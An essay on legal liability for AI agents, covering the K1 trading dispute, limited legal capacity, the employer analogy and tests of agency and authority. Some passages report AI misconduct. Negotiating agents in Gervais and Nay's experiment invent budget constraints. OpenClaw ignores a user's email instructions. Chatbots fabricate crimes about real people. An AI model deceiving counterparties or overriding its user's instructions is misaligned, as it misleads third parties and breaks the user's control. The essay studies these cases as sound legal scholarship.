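The real dispute was between two companies, and the fund manager sued first. According to Bloomberg's *‘Captain Magic’ Clashes With Tycoon Over $5 Billion Hedge Fund*, Costa's firm, Tyndaris, claimed $3 million in unpaid fees from Li's investment company. Li's company countersued for $23 million for misrepresentation, saying that Tyndaris had exaggerated what K1 could do. The article cites Insurance Journal's *Going to Court Over Losses When Robot Is to Blame* (2019), which instead presents the dispute as a tycoon's pursuit of the salesman who had talked him into the investment.

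On the morning of 14 February 2018, K1 predicted that the S&P 500 would rise and ordered $1.5 billion of futures on the index. Then new figures showed that US inflation had risen faster than expected. The index fell far enough to trigger the 1.4 percent stop-loss, and the account lost $20.5 million. The index recovered within hours. Financial Advisor's *Who to Take to Court When a Robot Loses Your Fortune* reports that Li's lawyers called the stop-loss threshold "crude and inappropriate".

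But the parties disagreed about who had set the threshold. Li said he had been told that K1 would use deep learning to work out a suitable level each day. Costa denied saying so and claimed to have told Li that humans would set it. Daniel Mattes, whose company 42.cx developed K1, told Bloomberg that the system was not designed to decide on stop-losses, according to Financial Advisor. It produced signals about the mood of the market, and Mattes said it was up to Tyndaris whether and how to act on them.

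If Costa and Mattes were right, a person made the decision that Beckers and Teubner call unlawful by choosing a number, and K1 contributed only a forecast. The forecast was wrong, but a wrong forecast about share prices is not in itself a breach of duty. Beckers and Teubner's own objection to strict liability depends on that point.

No court decided who was right. The case settled in May 2020, according to Collyer Bristow's *How has AI impacted litigation?* (2025), without a judgment on how K1 worked or what Tyndaris had promised. The questions that the court would have faced were almost all about people. Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019), by lawyers who had read the parties' submissions, lists what Tyndaris had said about K1, whether it had enough expertise to run the system, how it had tested it, whether it had behaved like a prudent manager, and how much human intervention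 was appropriate. (Li's company had wanted a fund that traded without any, to keep out emotion and bias.)

If Li's company had lost on all of these points, it would have recovered nothing. Beckers and Teubner want to close this gap, but the result may not have been unjust. Tyndaris had never guaranteed a profit, according to its lawyers, and someone who commits $2.5 billion to an untried trading strategy knows that it may lose money. A person injured by a program they never chose to deal with would be a better example of the gap.

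### What a reasonable algorithm would have done

A court needs a standard for deciding whether an algorithm breached a duty. Beckers and Teubner cite two 2018 articles whose titles suggest one: Ryan Abbott's *The Reasonable Computer* and Karni Chagal-Feferkorn's *The Reasonable Algorithm*. The German edition has a section on the reasonable algorithm.

Courts judge negligence by comparing what someone did with what a reasonable person would have done in their place, with little regard to their state of mind. A learner who drives as well as they can but hits a cyclist whom a competent driver would have avoided is negligent. The standard is fairly easy to apply to software because a judge can compare a program's output with a better one without considering intent.

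Choosing what to compare an algorithm with is harder. Suppose a hospital's program misses 5 broken bones in every 1,000 X-rays, and its radiologists used to miss 30. One of the 5 is a break that any trainee would have spotted. If the standard is a reasonable radiologist, the program breached its duty in that case, and the hospital has to pay even though its patients are safer than before. The program may have done nothing wrong by the standard of other good programs, if they all miss that kind of break too. The human standard can also be too lenient. If similar programs routinely find hairline fractures that no radiologist can see, a program that misses one would meet the human standard despite performing badly.

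Who benefits from the standard depends on the liability rule that applies now. Abbott, like Beckers and Teubner, would judge the computer's act and not its design. He offers this test as a replacement for strict liability to suppliers whose machines are safer than a reasonable person, so it would reduce what they pay. In the German proposal, the same kind of test would make careful users pay where they now owe nothing.

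A court could have applied the test to K1, if K1 did set the stop-loss. Experts would have had to say whether a competent trading system would have chosen 1.4 percent that day, given the information available in the morning. The recovery a few hours later would prove little, because a looser threshold would have lost more money if the index had kept falling.

Reasonableness does not help with wrongs that depend on a state of mind, such as fraud. The German edition looks for equivalents to the mental elements in contract law. Chopra and White suggest inferring the software's intentions from its behaviour, since that is the best way to make sense of what it does. If a shopping website sends the buyer the correct confirmation and updates the seller's stock, it has done all that an intention to sell requires. This works well enough for a sale, but it would be much harder to decide from behaviour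 alone whether a program that published a falsehood meant to deceive.

### Whether the law needs the status

Official opinion in Britain is against this view. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts backed by the Ministry of Justice, has published a statement on harm caused by AI. Ashurst reports that the January 2026 version starts from the premise that AI has no separate legal personality. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the Taskforce considers English common law flexible enough to deal with such harm. The Taskforce expects contracts to allocate most of the liability, negligence law to cover much of the rest, and judges to adapt existing rules by analogy.

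American judges seem to do the same. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* describes a July 2026 study of 559 federal court opinions in which AI played a part in the arguments. The courts relied mainly on existing doctrines and rarely made new rules for AI.

These findings show how courts decide cases, but not whether victims get compensation. As Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* explains, negligence requires both carelessness and foreseeable harm, so it does not help the victim of an error that no careful user could have foreseen. Beckers and Teubner cite a Federal Court of Justice decision about a faulty traffic light for the same gap in German law. Existing doctrines may therefore be adequate for the cases that reach a judgment and still leave some victims without compensation.

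The objection is stronger in contract law. Chopra and White conclude that personhood is neither necessary nor desirable to explain the contracts that software makes, because other theories already explain them. For instance, an operator who offers to be bound by whatever the software agrees to has made an ordinary offer to the world. The tool view also binds the user to such contracts without giving the software any special status. Limited capacity mainly adds a way for the user to escape a contract by arguing that the program exceeded its authority.

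For torts, the status does more, but a legislature could achieve the same thing without it by making users liable whenever a program does something that would be negligent if a person did it. The status would be more useful to judges, who cannot write statutes. Beckers and Teubner argue that courts could grant limited capacity themselves, as they have done for some associations of people. Perhaps they could, but a judge who hesitates to hold careful users liable is unlikely to hesitate less if doing so first requires recognising a new legal subject. García-Micó, who reviewed the 2021 book in the *European Review of Private Law*, does not raise this problem, accepts that vicarious liability requires the one who caused the damage to be a person, and praises the rules for balancing compensation, innovation and prevention.

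In an earlier report, FIDIS, a European research project on identity in the information society, found that interpreting and extending existing law worked well enough for the technology of the time. It expected that limited personhood combined with strict liability would probably be a good solution sooner or later, and sooner for software agents than for other new entities.

### An agent without money

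Mik's objection that software has no assets is a serious one against full personhood, because a victim who could sue only the program would win a judgment they could not collect. The objection has less force against limited capacity, under which the principal pays the victim.

An algorithm's limited legal capacity matters to the principal, who cannot recover money from the program, and to outsiders who deal with a program that has no authority. When a human agent makes a contract without authority, the other party can sue the agent if the principal is not bound. Chopra and White count this right as the one advantage that full personhood would have over the status of a Roman slave, but they consider it minor because people rarely rely on it in practice. They suggest that the other party might still have a claim against the software's designer under product liability law.

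### Who could hide behind whom

Making software a legal person might let people blame it for their own decisions. Beckers and Teubner think current law already lets them do so. They quote the philosopher Christian List, who warns that firms could escape liability for risky decisions by delegating them to AI and then pointing to its autonomy. Under Beckers and Teubner's regime, that defence would help prove the claimant's case, because the program's autonomy is one of the conditions for holding the user liable.

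Shruti Rajagopalan takes the worry further in a 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*. For two thousand years the law has given legal personality to things that are not human, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. Rajagopalan argues that this worked because each of them acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent, by contrast, can act without any legal status, and sometimes nobody can identify a human who is responsible for it. Making such a program a legal person would give a claimant a defendant to name, but no representative to question, no money, and no way to stop the program.

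Most of this does not apply to limited capacity, because an agent with limited capacity always has a principal. If a firm builds and runs its own agent, or if the developer and the deployer are different firms but both are known, the victim has someone to sue. Rajagopalan's hardest category is the agent with no identifiable developer or deployer, perhaps a program that someone started anonymously and abandoned. The German regime does not cover this case, since it requires a user who delegated the task and whom the victim can find. According to Rajagopalan, agency law, product liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability all fail in this category for the same reason.

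The paper's remedy comes from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones and motor carriers. It would require registration, identification, verification, proof that someone can pay, records over the system's whole life, and a way to suspend the system. These requirements would help a claimant under any theory of liability, including one that treats the program as an agent. But they do not settle whether a careful user should pay, which is the question limited capacity was meant to answer.

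### The café with the program as its agent

In version A, the owner can argue that the program had no authority to sign the contract, a defence that the tool view rules out. The owner would still have to pay the 18,000 euros if the café had led the seller to believe that the program could place such an order. Otherwise the owner would not be bound, and the seller could not sue the program for exceeding its authority, although it could sue a human assistant for doing so. The seller is therefore worse off than under the tool view, and the owner is better off.

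Version B has the opposite outcome. The owner delegated the buying of coffee, but the program decided on its own to publish an accusation that, we assume, no programmer could have foreseen. A reasonable buyer, human or otherwise, does not publicly accuse a rival supplier without checking the facts. If the supplier can prove that it lost customers as a result, the owner has to compensate it, however careful the owner was.

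The one obstacle is that the owner never asked the program to publish anything, and an American court would ask whether the posting fell within the scope of the job. The five conditions require that the owner delegated a task and that the program acted wrongfully, but not that the wrongful act fell within the scope of the task.

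## The view that agency rules can be borrowed without making the algorithm a person

Several American scholars want people to answer for their programs roughly as they answer for human helpers, but don't think the program needs legal status for this. They would keep the agency rules that make a principal responsible and leave out those that treat the agent as a person. They disagree about how much of agency law to borrow, and therefore about whether a café owner who was careful still has to pay for harm caused by the program.

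### Risky agents without intentions

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) starts from the concern that a firm could escape liability by giving work to software, because much of the law depends on what a defendant knew or meant to do. For example, an American politician who sues for defamation has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A program knows nothing in this sense, and the people behind it may never have seen the statement.

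Ayres and Balkin would close the loophole with two techniques that courts already apply to people. Courts can ascribe an intention, as they do when someone acts knowing that an injury is practically certain to follow, or they can disregard intention and compare the conduct with an objective standard, such as reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. If a human would be liable only for recklessness, knowledge or purpose, they would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. Where the law already holds people to a higher standard than reasonable care, that standard would still apply when they use software. For example, a firm that lets a program manage its clients' savings would still owe those clients a very high standard of care.

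This sometimes makes the law stricter for software than for people. A columnist who makes a careless mistake about a senator is not liable, but a company whose chatbot makes the same mistake might be. Ayres and Balkin reply that the lenient standards exist to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove that a person accused of online threats understood that they were frightening people, because cautious speakers might otherwise avoid saying things that are legal. But a program has no political liberty and does not censor itself out of fear.

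A company that had to pay for its chatbot's careless statements about politicians could make the chatbot refuse to discuss them, and readers would lose true statements along with false ones. Ayres and Balkin consider readers' interests, but answer only that the law does not excuse a malicious falsehood because someone wanted to hear it.

Their main example is a chatbot that invents a list of crimes when someone asks what a named person has done. They compare the model to a defectively designed product, and would not ask whether a reasonable journalist would have checked the list, because a language model does not research a topic before answering. Its makers should choose training material carefully, test the model, filter out harmful statements and keep updating it. Warning users that it makes things up would not excuse a careless design. If one company trained the model, another adapted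 it and a third offered it to the public, each company's duty would depend on its role.

People who publish a chatbot's output would face ordinary defamation law. Someone who asks for damaging material about a public figure, true or not, acts with actual malice. Other users should take reasonable steps to check the output before publishing it, at least until models invent facts so rarely that people can reasonably rely on them.

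Ayres and Balkin treat copyright in much the same way. Infringement does not require intent, but in the United States wilful infringement can cost up to $150,000 per work. A model cannot infringe wilfully, so they would look at the precautions its developer took. AI companies often defend their use of copyrighted works as fair use, an exception to copyright. Ayres and Balkin would allow this defence only to companies that take reasonable steps against copying, such as blocking outputs that reproduce long passages and removing material when its owner asks. A company that took reasonable steps would keep the defence even if some copying still occurred.

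In both examples, the wrong lies in careless design or use. This is hard to reconcile with another of their principles, that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with software. A newspaper must pay when its reporter carelessly defames a local builder, even if it trained and supervised the reporter well. If it used a program instead, then under the comparison with products, someone would have to pay only if the program's design or use had been careless. Ayres and Balkin also say that people should answer for what programs do on their behalf, much as employers do, and they include strict liability among the possible standards. But they do not explain when the employer's rule applies and when the design rule does, and a careful user's liability depends on which rule applies.

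### The employer analogy

In *AI Entities as AI Agents*, Anat Lior (2020) describes a growing dispute among scholars and industry figures over who should pay for accidents involving AI. Lior proposes applying *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), the rule that makes employers pay for their employees' torts. Lior argues that the agency analogy fits AI better than comparisons with products, animals, electronic persons or slaves, and expects this liability rule to compensate victims while allowing the industry to keep developing.

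The choice of analogy affects what a victim has to prove. Someone harmed by a product usually has to prove a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings. American law generally makes a dog's keeper strictly liable if the keeper knew that the dog was abnormally dangerous. When an employee causes the harm, a court asks whether the employee did the job carelessly on that occasion.

The employee comparison suits the hospital program because the program can recommend the wrong drug to one patient even if it performs too well overall to be called defective. The hospital would pay compensation, as it would for a doctor's negligent mistake.

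However, the employer's rule applies only if the employee has committed a tort, which is partly why Beckers and Teubner proposed limited legal capacity for algorithms. Without that capacity, courts could apply the rule only by treating the program's conduct as if a person had done it. That would be a legal fiction, a device the law often uses.

### Status, attribution and governance

Daniel Gervais and John Nay defend such a fiction in *The Phantom Agent*. They distinguish between status (whether something is a legal person with rights), attribution (whose conduct an act counts as, and whether it counts as intentional) and governance (practical means of managing risk and compensating victims, such as regulation and insurance). They argue that a court can attribute a program's conduct to people without ruling on the program's status.

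Supporters of this view think the law has always used intent more to decide consequences than to describe what happens in someone's head. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man in Virginia signed a paper selling his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because the buyer could reasonably take him seriously. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, of crimes that require intent.

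The corporate example shows that attribution does not require a mind, but not that it can occur without legal personhood, since corporations are legal persons. American legislation on electronic transactions is a better precedent, because it lets programs make binding contracts for their users while still treating the programs as tools.

To decide when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, Gervais and Nay propose five factors:

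- how far the system chose its own course, beyond what anyone told it to do
- whether it kept pursuing its goal when it met obstacles
- whether its makers designed it to win people's trust
- how hard it is to explain afterwards why it acted as it did
- how risky the setting is, as in health care or services for children

A system's conduct might count as intentional in tort law but not in criminal law.

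Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to test whether AI agents behave in ways that courts take as signs of intention. In one, an agent had to build a web server with a login system while files went missing, permissions failed and settings became corrupted. It never switched to a different goal in 50 trials, even when it gave up. It succeeded most often when every kind of failure happened at once, because it then abandoned the broken tools and tried something new.

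In the other experiment, two AI agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They reached an agreement every time, but they also made up budget ceilings and cost constraints without being told to bluff. A human agent's lies generally bind the principal if they fall within the agent's authority, and Gervais and Nay would apply the same rule to the AI agents' lies.

The negotiation result is the more useful of the two. A firm that uses a program to negotiate can now expect it to bluff, and will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen a false statement. Persistence alone is weak evidence of intention, because a chess program also keeps trying to win whatever its opponent does.

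The list of factors mixes evidence that conduct was purposeful (initiative and persistence) with reasons to make it easier for a victim to win (opacity and a risky setting). It would be odd to say that a person probably acted on purpose because nobody could explain what they did. Gervais and Nay acknowledge that the factors do not prove real intent and only justify attribution. For opacity, they also suggest the more direct approach of letting courts draw conclusions against a defendant who controlled a system and cannot explain its behaviour.

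Gervais and Nay see *Garcia v. Character.AI* as an example of their approach. The lawsuit concerns the suicide of a fourteen-year-old who had become deeply attached to a chatbot. The company argued that the chatbot was a neutral tool and its output protected speech. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case on those grounds. According to Gervais and Nay, the court considered whether the company's design choices had created an unreasonable risk and whether the company should have foreseen that users would become dependent. A supporter of the tool view could accept this reasoning, since the claim is about what the company did.

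Gervais and Nay reject the objection that attributing conduct to a program makes it a person under another name. They argue that personhood has consequences throughout the law, while attribution can differ from one area to another, and that responsibility stays with humans and the program gets no rights. These are good arguments against full personhood, but they hardly affect limited legal capacity, which is as restricted as attribution. Gervais and Nay concede that if personhood is only a bundle of legal rules, as Thomas Buocz and Iris Eisenberger have argued, the disagreement "narrows considerably".

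Whether a careful user is liable matters more than what the algorithm is called. Gervais and Nay describe *respondeat superior* as treating an agent's conduct as evidence about the principal's design choices, the scope of the agent's authority and the allocation of risk. This is a strange description, because the rule applies however good the employer's own choices were. If a program's conduct is only evidence about its principal, a careful principal can rebut that evidence and owe nothing.

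Gervais and Nay accept that fault-based liability will often be insufficient. They suggest compulsory insurance, compensation funds or enterprise liability, which are all governance measures. Their attribution rules therefore do not determine whether a careful user has to pay.

### Agency law as a specification for engineers

Deven Desai, a law professor, and Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, borrow the least from agency law. They treat it as a specification, a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look to engineering for ways to satisfy it. Software cannot consent to a relationship, and the threat of a lawsuit does not deter it. Kolt (2026) also doubts that the usual incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on AI agents. Desai and Riedl think this doubt overlooks what engineers can do.

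They also criticise Ayres and Balkin for writing about software as if it could be negligent or owe fiduciary care. They fear this will encourage companies to blame their programs. The criticism is a little unfair, because Ayres and Balkin say plainly that programs "are not the responsible actors".

Desai and Riedl rely heavily on application programming interfaces (APIs), which specify how one program can request something from another and what it will get back. A language model by itself only produces text. To buy a book, it has to produce a request in the form that the shop's API requires, and the shop's system has to accept it. The shop's system may then send a request to the buyer's bank, which can refuse. The model also needs information about which APIs exist, which developers usually supply in instructions that the user does not see.

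In one of Desai and Riedl's examples, a historian called Marla asks a program to acquire any references to an obscure theory but forgets to set a maximum price. The program finds a rare book that two automated pricing systems have pushed up to $24 million, as happened to a book about flies on Amazon in 2011. It tries to buy the book, but the card company declines the payment because it exceeds Marla's credit limit. Marla could also set a lower spending limit or ask the bank for an alert whenever a payment exceeds $250. Desai and Riedl think such controls may restrain a program better than the threat of a lawsuit restrains a person.

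The controls catch only mistakes that somebody has set up a check for. The card company would have stopped the $24 million purchase but might well have approved a $2,400 book that Marla did not want. Some AI agents can also operate a computer directly, with its mouse and keyboard or by typing commands, so they do not need a separate API for every service. Desai and Riedl mention one such program, OpenClaw, which ignored a security researcher's instructions about archiving emails. An API could not have done much to prevent this, because the program had permission to use the email account.

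Desai and Riedl propose training for problems that APIs do not solve. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Desai and Riedl would add loyalty, to stop a shopping program from favouring a seller that has a deal with the program's maker. They would also train programs to disclose that they are acting for someone, although agency law does not require this, so that a hotel or restaurant could decide whether to deal with them. They also suggest that a program explain its plan before doing anything irreversible. A user who had asked it to send an urgent document could then object to an expensive courier before the program paid for one.

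These precautions are sensible and could prevent many losses, but they do not determine who bears the losses that remain. Training a program to be loyal does not put it under a duty. A principal can sue a human agent who secretly takes a commission, whereas the user of a disloyal program needs a claim against a company. Desai and Riedl want the companies behind AI agents to be responsible for them, and suggest that tests for conflicts of interest could help show whether a company had followed good practice. They think product liability is perhaps the better framework when a program harms an outsider, though they are unsure how well it works for software.

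### What the agent's duties are for

All of these writers face DeMott's objection to selective borrowing. A program does not consent to the relationship, owes no loyalty and cannot be personally liable. Whether the principal can still be held liable without these features depends on the purpose they serve in agency between humans.

The agent's consent mainly protects the agent, since nobody should owe another person loyal service without agreeing to it, and a program does not need that protection. The principal's consent is still necessary, because otherwise any stranger could run up debts in the café's name. But the principal can consent without the program's cooperation. According to Gervais and Nay, the decision to use a system for transactions supplies the intent that contract law requires.

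An agent's duty of loyalty protects the principal. If a waiter scalds a customer, the customer can sue the café whether or not the waiter was loyal, so victims lose nothing when the agent is an algorithm that owes no loyalty. An employer who is liable for an employee's mistakes at least gets enforceable duties in return, which the user of an algorithm does not. This seems hard on a café owner who bought the program from someone else, but less so on a firm that built its own and decided how to train it.

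Personal liability gives a human agent a reason to be careful and lets the principal recover some of the loss. Ayres and Balkin would instead aim the incentives at the people who design, train and use the program, because those people can change how it behaves. A user who has paid a victim would then have to recover the money from the developer, if a contract or product liability law allowed it.

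Supporters of this view can also point out that lawmakers have already borrowed agency rules selectively. The electronic-transactions statutes bind a user to a program's contracts, although the program has not agreed to anything and has no duties to anyone. Gervais and Nay regard this selectivity as an advantage, because courts can decide in each area which consequences make sense. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, agrees that agency law's current tools are inadequate for AI agents, but would rework them rather than abandon them.

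This answer is convincing for contracts. In tort law, though, the agent's duties also define what counts as a wrong, so if the program has no duties, a court needs another standard. The court can ask whether the people behind the program were careful, but then a careful user owes nothing. Or it can ask what a careful person would have done in the program's place, and make the user pay if the program did worse. Agency rules can therefore be borrowed without requiring the agent's consent, loyalty or money, but the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs still requires a standard of conduct for the program itself.

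### The café under borrowed rules

In version A, the program signs a contract for 1,500 euros a month despite the owner's limit of 500. Ayres and Balkin would not let the owner object that he or she did not know what the program was doing. They do not discuss spending limits, but they accept that contracts depend on what the other side could reasonably understand, and the seller could not see the limit. Gervais and Nay would probably say that the program lacked actual authority, but that the owner is bound if the café presented the program as its buyer and the seller reasonably relied on that. Lior's analogy concerns torts, so it does not decide the case.

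Desai and Riedl would try to prevent the contract. The owner could put the 500-euro limit into the payment system as well as the instructions, and the bank would refuse the first payment of 1,500 euros. But if the program had already signed, the café might still owe the money, so the program would also need a control on signing contracts, such as having to ask the owner first.

Lior disagrees more with Ayres and Balkin about version B, in which the program publishes a false accusation against a rival supplier. Under Lior's analogy, the café pays, however careful the owner was, if the posting was part of the program's job and would have been a tort by an employee. Under Ayres and Balkin's comparison with products, a court would examine the developer's safeguards against defamation and the owner's supervision, and the supplier would get nothing if both were reasonable.

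Gervais and Nay think that a broad mandate increases the principal's exposure to liability, so much depends on the instructions. An instruction to keep coffee in stock hardly covers public accusations, but one to get the best deal by any available means might. Desai and Riedl would not give a coffee-buying program access to a service for posting reviews, and would expect it to be trained to refuse to defame anyone. If it published the accusation anyway, they would probably say that the supplier should bring a product liability claim against the developer.

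## Where agency begins and where authority ends

A court that wanted to treat the café's program like a human assistant would first have to decide whether the program was more than a tool, and then whether it had acted within its authority. Lawyers have several tests for each question, and they often give different results, partly because the people who propose them want different parties to pay.

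### Three tests for an agent

For Teubner, an algorithm is an agent if someone delegates a decision under uncertainty to it. In a 2019 essay in German, Teubner divided this test into three parts: the program has to choose between alternatives, it has to do so by balancing several criteria, and its programmer can neither predict its behaviour nor explain it afterwards, but can only correct it once something has gone wrong. The program does not have to be intelligent or self-aware. It does not have to learn by itself either, because that condition would leave people without compensation for harm done by programs that programmers still correct.

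In 2018 Teubner wrote that autonomous programs also pursue their own goals. Taken literally, this would exclude a program that buys coffee only because a café owner told it to, so the three-part version is easier to use.

Under the common law, agency depends instead on legal status, and only a person can be an agent. Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that the American Law Institute's definition of a person covers anything with the capacity to hold rights and owe duties, which includes companies and governments but not animals or computer programs. To exclude programs, the Institute relied on a 2000 article by Joseph Sommer, who argued that a program owes no duties, has no will because it only follows its programming, cannot be sued, and has no interests of its own.

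Powell objects that Sommer was thinking of simple programs, whereas newer systems can deal with events nobody planned for. This objection weakens the argument about will, but not the arguments about duties and lawsuits, which depend on legal status rather than ability.

Powell also describes a possible way around the rule. The law professor Shawn Bayern has suggested that some American states' company laws would let someone put a program in control of a limited liability company with no members. The company would be a legal person and could therefore be an agent, even though the program made all its decisions. Legislatures could prevent this by amending the laws.

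In *Acting with AI*, Yiheng Yao of Stanford University proposes a test based on who planned the harmful step. Courts would read the interaction log, a timestamped record of the user's instructions, the program's messages and each piece of outside software it used. Two of the three types of interaction Yao distinguishes are pure tool use and autonomous drift. In pure tool use, a person directs every step, as with a calculator. In autonomous drift, the program changes its intermediate goals or acts without checking with the user, and so departs from any plan the user could be said to have endorsed.

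Collaboration lies between these and has two forms. One amounts to delegation, in which the person sets a goal and the program works out how to reach it. The other amounts to advice, in which the program makes a recommendation and a person decides whether to follow it. Yao's example of advice is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

The theory behind this comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that people act together when they intend the joint activity, their plans fit together, they respond to each other, they stay committed, and they all know this about one another. Yao does not think software meets these conditions, but it can seem to, which leads users to supervise it less. Yao uses the conditions to find where the apparent cooperation broke down.

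### A formula, a navigation app and a purchasing agent

The tests agree about simple software and disagree about almost everything else:

| Test | Spreadsheet formula | Navigation app | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teubner | Tool | Depends on whether a programmer can explain or predict its routes | Agent |
| Common law | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Yao | Tool | Adviser | Delegate, if it plans the purchase itself |

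A navigation app chooses between routes and balances time, distance and tolls, so it meets the first two parts of Teubner's test. If it calculates the quickest route from a list of speed limits, a programmer can explain the result, and the app is a tool. If it predicts traffic with a neural network, it may be an agent. Suppose one app of each kind sends a lorry down the same private road, and the lorry damages the surface. It seems odd for the landowner's rights to depend on which app the driver had installed. The boundary between tool and agent would also move whenever researchers got better at explaining neural networks.

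Yao's description fits the app better. Yao lists navigation routes among the recommendations that people follow, and would expect the person to use some judgement and the developer to make the program's uncertainty visible. A driver who follows the app's route into a river has ignored better evidence that was visible through the windscreen.

Teubner and Yao agree that a purchasing agent is more than a tool, but they draw nearly opposite conclusions about who should pay. Teubner argues that the user should, because the user delegated the decision, while Yao sees reason to hold the developer or deployer liable instead, because the user did not choose the means. A court that adopted one of these tests without noticing the liability rule that comes with it could easily make the wrong party pay.

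Yao also classifies the harmful step rather than the whole program. The purchasing agent is an adviser when it only lists offers and the café owner picks one, but becomes a delegate if it picks an offer itself an hour later.

*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) draws a useful distinction between unpredictable outputs and unpredictable actions. Nobody can predict exactly what picture an image generator will make, but it will always make a picture, and the user can throw it away. Some newer programs also choose what to do next. The distinction suggests that it is better to ask what such a program is able to do than whether a programmer can explain its choice. A program that orders coffee from one of three approved suppliers may be unpredictable in a small way, but one with an email account and a web browser could do things that have little to do with coffee.

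### What the principal has permitted

Once a court decides to apply agency rules, it has to determine the limits of the agent's authority. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, while apparent authority depends on what the third party reasonably believes.

Actual authority depends partly on what the agent believes, so the concept is awkward to apply to software, which may not believe anything. A court could instead ask what a reasonable assistant would have understood from the same instructions. This would not be a large change, because a human agent's belief must already be reasonable to create authority.

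Actual authority can have limits that the instructions don't state. Under the American Law Institute's rules, the agent must believe when it acts that the principal wants it to do so, and its authority ends if circumstances change so much that it should realise the principal would no longer agree. If a burst pipe closes the café for two months, a human assistant stops ordering coffee even if nobody tells them to. A program may not know about the pipe, or may have read the plumber's email without connecting it to the coffee. Its next order would be within the 500-euro limit but probably outside its authority.

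Instructions can also conflict. If the price of a month's coffee rises to 600 euros, the program cannot both keep coffee in stock and stay under 500 euros. A reasonable assistant would ask the owner which mattered more, so a program that chose one without asking would have a weak claim to authority.

### What an outsider may believe

An agent cannot create apparent authority just by claiming authority, because the outsider's belief must come from the principal's words or conduct. If the café's program emails a coffee roaster that it may spend 2,000 euros a month, and the roaster has no other reason to think so, the café is not bound. On the tool view, however, the email is the café's own statement, so the roaster can rely on it.

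According to Mik, DeMott suggests that apparent authority could provide "anchor points for liability" when someone presents a tool to outsiders, even though the tool is not a legal agent. A firm could not then escape a program's promise by proving that it never told the program to make it. The American Law Institute's wording gives this some support, because apparent authority can belong to "an agent or other actor" and therefore does not require a genuine agency relationship. It is less certain whether a program counts as an actor.

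Mik replies that the doctrine requires the outsider to see two entities, a principal and someone acting for it. A customer who uses a shopping bot on Amazon's website probably thinks they are dealing with Amazon, much as the tribunal in *Moffatt* regarded the airline's chatbot as part of its website. The doctrine is even harder to apply if the software works in the background or deals only with another program.

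Mik is probably right about Amazon, but many programs now write to strangers as somebody's assistant. A roaster who gets an email from "the purchasing assistant at the café" sees two entities, the café and its assistant. Mik also thinks the tool view makes the doctrine of apparent authority redundant, but the doctrine can limit liability as well as create it. Suppose a guest talks a hotel's chatbot into selling a year's stay for one euro. No reasonable guest would believe the hotel had authorised this, so the chatbot has no apparent authority. On the tool view, the hotel made the offer itself and would have to rely on the rules about mistakes.

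A principal can also become liable by doing nothing. Under the American Law Institute's rules, a person who carelessly causes others to believe in an agent's authority, or who notices the belief and doesn't take reasonable steps to correct it, may be liable to someone who relied on it. A café owner who sees the program introduce itself to suppliers as "head of purchasing" should tell them if it lacks that authority. Switching the program off may not be enough, because apparent authority lasts as long as outsiders can reasonably believe that the agent still has permission.

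### Approval after the fact

A principal who discovers that an agent has exceeded its authority can still approve what it did. Lawyers call this ratification, and it gives the act the same effect as if the agent had acted with actual authority. DeMott writes in *Ratification* that the principal must know all the material facts and that the approval must identify the act.

The Colorado case *Siener v. Zeff* (2008) shows how specific the approval has to be. A lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and disappeared with the money. The client then recovered $25,000 from the state bar's client protection fund, and the other motorist's insurer argued that this ratified the settlement. The court held that ratification was not clear without further investigation of the facts.

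A principal can ratify a deal without words, by keeping its benefit or by staying silent when earlier dealings have given the other party reason to treat silence as agreement. A program's log could make it easier to prove that the principal knew the facts, but only if the principal had read it.

DeMott compares the right to ratify to an option, because the principal can wait to see how the market moves. After the café's program signs a coffee contract, the owner may want to keep it if coffee prices double and disown it if they fall, even though the roaster has meanwhile turned other customers away. The law therefore also limits ratification in fairness to the other party.

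It is not obvious that anyone can ratify what a program did. The American Law Institute reports a case about an advertising text message in which a federal appeals court applied its rules and held that companies could not ratify the act of a sender that was not their agent. Read strictly, this excludes programs. But the rule also covers someone who only claims to act as an agent, and a program that signs its emails on the café's behalf does at least that. (On the tool view the owner is already bound, so there is nothing to ratify.)

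### Detours and frolics

Authority matters mainly for contracts. For torts, a court asks whether an employee was acting within the scope of employment, which can include acts the employer has forbidden. A delivery driver has no authority to speed, but the employer still pays if the driver hits a cyclist while speeding to a delivery.

Courts distinguish between a detour, which is a small departure from the job, and a frolic, which takes the employee outside it altogether. An employer remains liable for a driver who goes two streets out of the way to buy lunch, but generally not for one who takes the van to the seaside for the weekend. The American Law Institute puts the limit at an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

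### Sorting cases by the log

Yao uses the idea of a frolic for programs that drift, and a different rule for programs that choose an unauthorised way of doing what the user wanted. To tell these cases apart, a court would look in the log for answers to four questions:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of declared subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as a means to an end?
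3. Was the step within the program's declared capabilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the program take a high-risk step without asking for confirmation? A step is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects third parties, has legal consequences or falls outside the user's ordinary environment.

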